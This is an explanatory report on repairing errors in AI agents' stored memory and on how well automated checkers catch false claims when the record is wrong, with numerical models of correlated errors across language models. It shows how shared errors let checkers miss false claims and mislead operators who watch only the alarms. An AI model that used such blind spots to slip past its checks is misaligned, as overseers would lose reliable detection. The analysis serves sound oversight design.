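The researchers had a language model record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, the model recorded about half of the true links, but following those links reached at least 95% of the conclusions that needed repair. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached about two thirds. The model had nearly always recorded enough facts to establish the conclusion. As long as none of those facts changes, the conclusion stands, even if others do.

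This seems to conflict with Retinraj's tests, where missing links spoiled many plans. Much of the difference probably comes from which links are missing. Chae and colleagues used yes-or-no facts and gave the model the rule behind each conclusion, so it could easily identify which facts were sufficient. Purchasing and scheduling plans have no such simple rule, and a missing link is more likely to matter.

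Some repair systems also rerun the work that used the wrong entry. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that deletes the wrong entry, follows the links to everything that used it and keeps any result that has independent support. It quarantines unsupported entries that still contain a detail from the wrong one, so people can inspect them but the agent can't use them. It then repeats only the steps needed to correct the last answer. In 150 test cases, this produced the right answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair.

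However, when the researchers reused the repaired memory, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases after the narrower repair, compared with 12.1% after the language model's repair. This may be because the system accepts a single unaffected source as independent support for a conclusion, even if that source covers only part of it. For example, it would keep a travel plan with a destination and a budget if the source supported only the destination. Repairing the memory also cannot reverse an action outside it, such as a refund the agent has already paid.

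### What a repair needs

Each repair depends on material that the system must have stored before the error came to light.

| Problem | Material needed for the repair |
|---|---|
| Extraction missed or misread a fact | the original source |
| An update deleted or changed a fact | an earlier version of the entry, or the source |
| Other entries repeat or build on the error | links between entries |
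| Replies repeated the error | a log of which entries each reply used |

If the retailer had kept only the latest text of each entry, nothing in its record would show that 60 days was wrong. Earlier versions wouldn't help in this case either, because the first version already contained the mistake.

The source must also be independent of the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that deleting a false rule doesn't change the logs of tasks in which an agent followed it. If the agent later draws lessons from those logs, it may produce the same rule again. They found associations between old and new rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it. The retailer would face this danger if a program learned return rules from past support chats in which the model had repeatedly promised 60 days. The program should extract the rules from the contract instead.

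Their experiments also give some support for keeping original material instead of relying on lessons drawn from it. Across three sets of tasks and three models, agents that retrieved logs of earlier tasks did better than agents that retrieved stored rules in seven of nine comparisons. Creating guidance from the logs for each task and then discarding it did better still in all nine.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in *LongMemEval-V2*, which tests memory for agents that use websites. A system that stored complete logs as files answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 57.8% for one that searched prepared collections of observations, events and notes. The first system also used a coding agent to look through the files, so the stored material explains only part of the difference. Because that system was much slower, original logs are better suited to investigating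 an error than to checking every reply.

An employee who has the contract and these links can mark the 60-day entry as wrong from the start and write a new one with 30 days. Software can then recalculate the stored deadlines and list the customers who received the wrong answer. The retailer still has to decide whether to honour the 60-day period for those customers, because correcting the record doesn't change the answer they already received.

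## Calculating what the check catches when the record is imperfect

If a few entries in the record are wrong, the check may catch most false claims or miss most of them, depending on whether the outputs contain the same mistakes as the record. A small numerical model with illustrative inputs shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them false. The record has a correct entry for 80% of the claims, a wrong entry for 5% and no entry for 15%. The checker flags 90% of the claims that conflict with their entry and, by mistake, 3% of the claims that match theirs. It doesn't flag claims without an entry. The 5% figure for wrong entries is optimistic, since none of the memory products Chen and colleagues tested scored above 62% for the accuracy of its entries.

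### When the mistakes are unrelated

We first assume that the output's errors are independent of the record's, so the record's entry is as likely to be correct, wrong or missing for a false claim as for a true one. We also assume that when a claim and its entry are both wrong, their values differ, so they still conflict.

| Entry in the record | Claims | False claims | False claims flagged | True claims flagged |
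|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 40 | 36 | 22.8 |
| Wrong | 50 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 42.75 |
| None | 150 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 38.25 | 65.55 |

The checker flags about 38 of the 50 false claims and raises about 66 false alarms. The wrong entries cause two thirds of these false alarms, although they cover only 5% of the claims.

To derive the share caught, let *x* be the share of false claims that conflict with their entry and *y* the share that match it. If the checker flags a share *d* of conflicts and a share *f* of matches, then

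```
share caught = d × x + f × y
```

Here *x* is 85% and *y* is zero, so the check catches 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5%, of false claims. A perfect checker would catch only 85%, because the other 15% have no entry in the record.

### When the model repeats the record's errors

Many systems copy the record into the working context, so the model reads the same entries the checker uses. Suppose the model repeats every wrong entry and still makes errors on 5% of the other claims. Then all 50 claims with a wrong entry are false, as are 47.5 of the other 950, for a total of 97.5 false claims.

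Only 40 of these conflict with a correct entry, and the checker flags 36 of them. The 50 repeated errors match their entries, so it flags 1.5 of those, by accident. In the formula, *x* has fallen to 41% and *y* has risen from zero to 51%.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 50 | 97.5 |
| False claims flagged | 38.25 | 37.5 |
| Share caught | 76.5% | 38.5% |
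| False alarms | 65.6 | 22.8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 37% | 62% |
| Undetected false claims | 11.75 | 60 |
| "Supported" claims that are false | 0.6% | 6.6% |

The number of undetected errors rose from about 12 to 60, and the false alarms disappeared because the model stopped contradicting the wrong entries. An operator who looked only at the alarms would think the system had improved, because there were fewer of them and a larger share were correct.

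Reading the record should also help the model where the entries are correct. If its error rate on those claims fell from 5% to 1%, there would be 65.5 false claims. The checker would catch 13% of them and miss about 57, and only 27% of its alarms would be correct. The accuracy of the alarms can therefore rise or fall while the number of undetected errors hardly changes, so we can't use that accuracy to judge whether the oversight works.

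A model that repeats every wrong entry is an extreme case. The false values that Jiang and colleagues planted led to wrong answers 45% of the time. If the model repeated wrong entries at that rate, about 33 errors would go undetected here.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Shared errors can also arise when the model never reads the record. The model that extracts the entries and the one that writes the replies may misread the same passage in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

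```
both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))
```

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both error rates are 5%, the overlap is 2.5 + 47.5 × *r* claims per thousand. A modest correlation of *r* = 0.3 would raise it from 2.5 claims to about 17.

The closest measurement to this use comes from medicine, where Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract the same 384 values from eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 values and Gemini on 21, and both were wrong on 15. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about one. These counts imply a correlation of 0.63 between the models' errors, but the figure is rough because there were only eight studies and six of the 15 shared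 errors came from one of them.

At that correlation, the record would also be wrong for about 32 of the 50 false claims. The check misses a false claim only if the record contains the same wrong value, and Vivekanantha and colleagues don't report how often that happens. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. When both models were wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% on another, compared with 13%.

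If the 60% figure holds, about 19 of the 50 false claims would match a wrong entry. The share caught would fall from 76.5% to about 51%, even though the model had never seen the record.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on the multiple-choice questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. It attributes many shared errors to tempting wrong options. Two models that extract a value from a document may agree on a wrong answer less often, because multiple-choice questions limit the possible wrong answers. But documents can contain tempting wrong answers too, such as the 60-day limit in the clause next to the one on returns.

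Kim and colleagues found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models. But more accurate models make fewer errors, so the number of shared errors can fall even as they make up a larger share of all errors.

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on whether one text follows from another, which is close to a checker's task. The number of independent votes that *k* judges with an average error correlation *r* are worth is

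```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The figure for human annotators on the same questions was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The sample deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible.

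Pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models in a large group fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, more than twice the number expected from the pairwise correlations.

### Using a different model for extraction

Using separate models for extraction, writing and checking avoids one known bias. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without knowing which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. This is a reason not to follow the design of VeriFact, in which Chung and colleagues used one model in every role.

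But using a model from a different family probably helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same claims and read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. For the 1,000 claims, if 60% of joint errors are identical, a drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would raise the share caught from about 61% to 65%.

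A different extractor also can't prevent the model from repeating wrong entries it reads. If it repeats them all, as in the second case above, and *W* is the number of wrong entries among the 850, then

```
undetected false claims = 11.75 + 0.965 × W
```

Almost every wrong entry adds an undetected error, so the extractor's accuracy matters more than who made it. Cutting wrong entries from 50 to 25 would reduce undetected errors from 60 to about 36.

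### A second extraction from the source

Extracting the facts a second time can reveal wrong entries in the record if a person resolves the disagreements between the two versions. But using the same model for both extractions is a weak test. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) found that repeated runs of one model generally agreed with each other more than with the correct answers.

Using a different model for the second extraction works better but still misses many errors. In the test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, comparing GPT-5.2's extraction with Gemini's would certainly have exposed ten of GPT-5.2's 25 errors. The other 15 would have been exposed only where the two models' wrong values differed. At the same rate, the second model in the retailer's system would also be wrong on 30 of the 50 wrong entries. If both models gave the same wrong value for all 30, a person who corrected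 every disagreement would reduce undetected errors from 60 to about 41. If they gave the same wrong value for 60% of the 30, 18 wrong entries would remain, with about 29 undetected errors.

Some shared errors come from the instructions and software around the models. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum level of debt. All four read the same selected passages and followed the same rules. Each output can be written as

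```
output = correct value + shared error + the model's own error
```

Subtracting one model's output from another's removes the correct value and the shared error, leaving only the errors specific to each model. This is why agreement hardly changed when Gun changed a shared rule to count limits found in attached contracts. The share of reports with a limit rose by about three percentage points for each model, while disagreement between any two models rose by at most 0.3 points.

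Other models then read a sample of the reports in full. About 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no limit contained one, and the four together missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that had one. All 16 limits missed in the main sample resulted from shared rules. In one case, all four models had extracted the limit correctly, but a rule requiring exact quotations rejected every quotation because the sentence ran across a page break. A second extraction should therefore select its own passages and use separately written instructions and tests.

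The second model can also review the first model's entry instead of starting from scratch. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a reviewing model that saw the document and the first extraction matched the correct values 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first model. In *DataRecycle* (2026), one model scored 80.5% at extracting values and 98.0% at diagnosing errors in existing records. Extraction and diagnosis are different tasks, and some of the errors had been planted, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. A reviewer that has seen the first answer is not independent of it, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the entry is correct.

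### Random audits against the source

In an audit, someone compares a random sample of entries with the source. The example record has 850 entries, 50 of them wrong. The table shows what an accurate auditor would find on average in two samples of 200.

| Sample compared with the source | Unrelated mistakes | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 entries | 12 wrong | 12 wrong |
| 200 claims marked "supported" | 1 false | 13 false |

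Auditing entries measures the quality of the record but can't show whether the model repeats the record's errors. Auditing supported claims can show this, which the alarms don't. It also weights entries by how often replies use them. In the example each entry supports one claim, but in practice an entry stating a return period might support thousands, and a small sample of entries could easily leave it out.

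If 12 of 200 sampled entries are wrong, the true share of wrong entries is probably between about 3% and 10%. This shows that the record has a problem, but correcting those 12 would leave 38 wrong entries and reduce undetected errors only from 60 to about 48. The 12 are more useful as clues to a faulty rule or prompt that may have produced others.

A sample without errors can come from a record that contains some. Gun's readers checked 40 of the 739 reports from which the software had selected no text and found no limits, but up to 8.5% of the 739 could still have contained one. An auditor would need to check about 300 entries and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the entries in a large record are wrong.

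Sampling entries also can't reveal missing ones. To find those, the auditor has to choose random passages from the source and check whether the record contains their facts, much as Gun's readers did with whole reports.

People should do at least part of the audit, because models used as auditors can share errors too. Gun reports that two models and two experts judged whether 100 replacement quotations kept the meaning of the originals. The models agreed with each other on 86, but both experts chose a different label from the models on six of those. The experts disagreed with each other on 17, so difficult cases need a third opinion or a clearer definition.

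A test that takes less work is to ask the models about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues point out that if two models both accept the two claims, they must share at least one error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is right. But if the record wrongly lists 60 days instead of 30, a checker will consistently accept 60 and reject 30, so the test won't detect the error.

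### Reviewing the entries that matter most

An operator who wants to correct errors rather than estimate their number can choose which entries to review. Suppose a fifth of the claims concern deadlines and refunds, and a false claim of this kind does 20 times as much harm as any other false claim. The retailer has an employee compare the 170 entries behind these claims with the contract. Ten of the entries are wrong, and the employee corrects nine. If the model repeats wrong entries, these corrections remove only about 14% of the undetected errors but about 60% of the harm. Reviewing 170 randomly chosen entries instead would remove about 14% of the harm.

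Ranking entries by their risk of error can also help. A random review of 100 entries would find about six of the 50 wrong ones. If a confidence score put 30 wrong entries among the first 100, a better score could add at most 20. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, use this calculation to judge whether improving the ranking is worthwhile. They also warn that correcting a detail used in many entries may not repair all of them, because an entry with the wrong customer and the wrong date is still wrong after somebody corrects the customer. In their simulations, a plan that ignored this left about four to five percentage points more errors than one that counted only complete repairs.

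Reviewers choose these entries for their importance or risk, so the error rate they find doesn't apply to the rest of the record. The retailer still needs a small random sample to estimate the error rate there.
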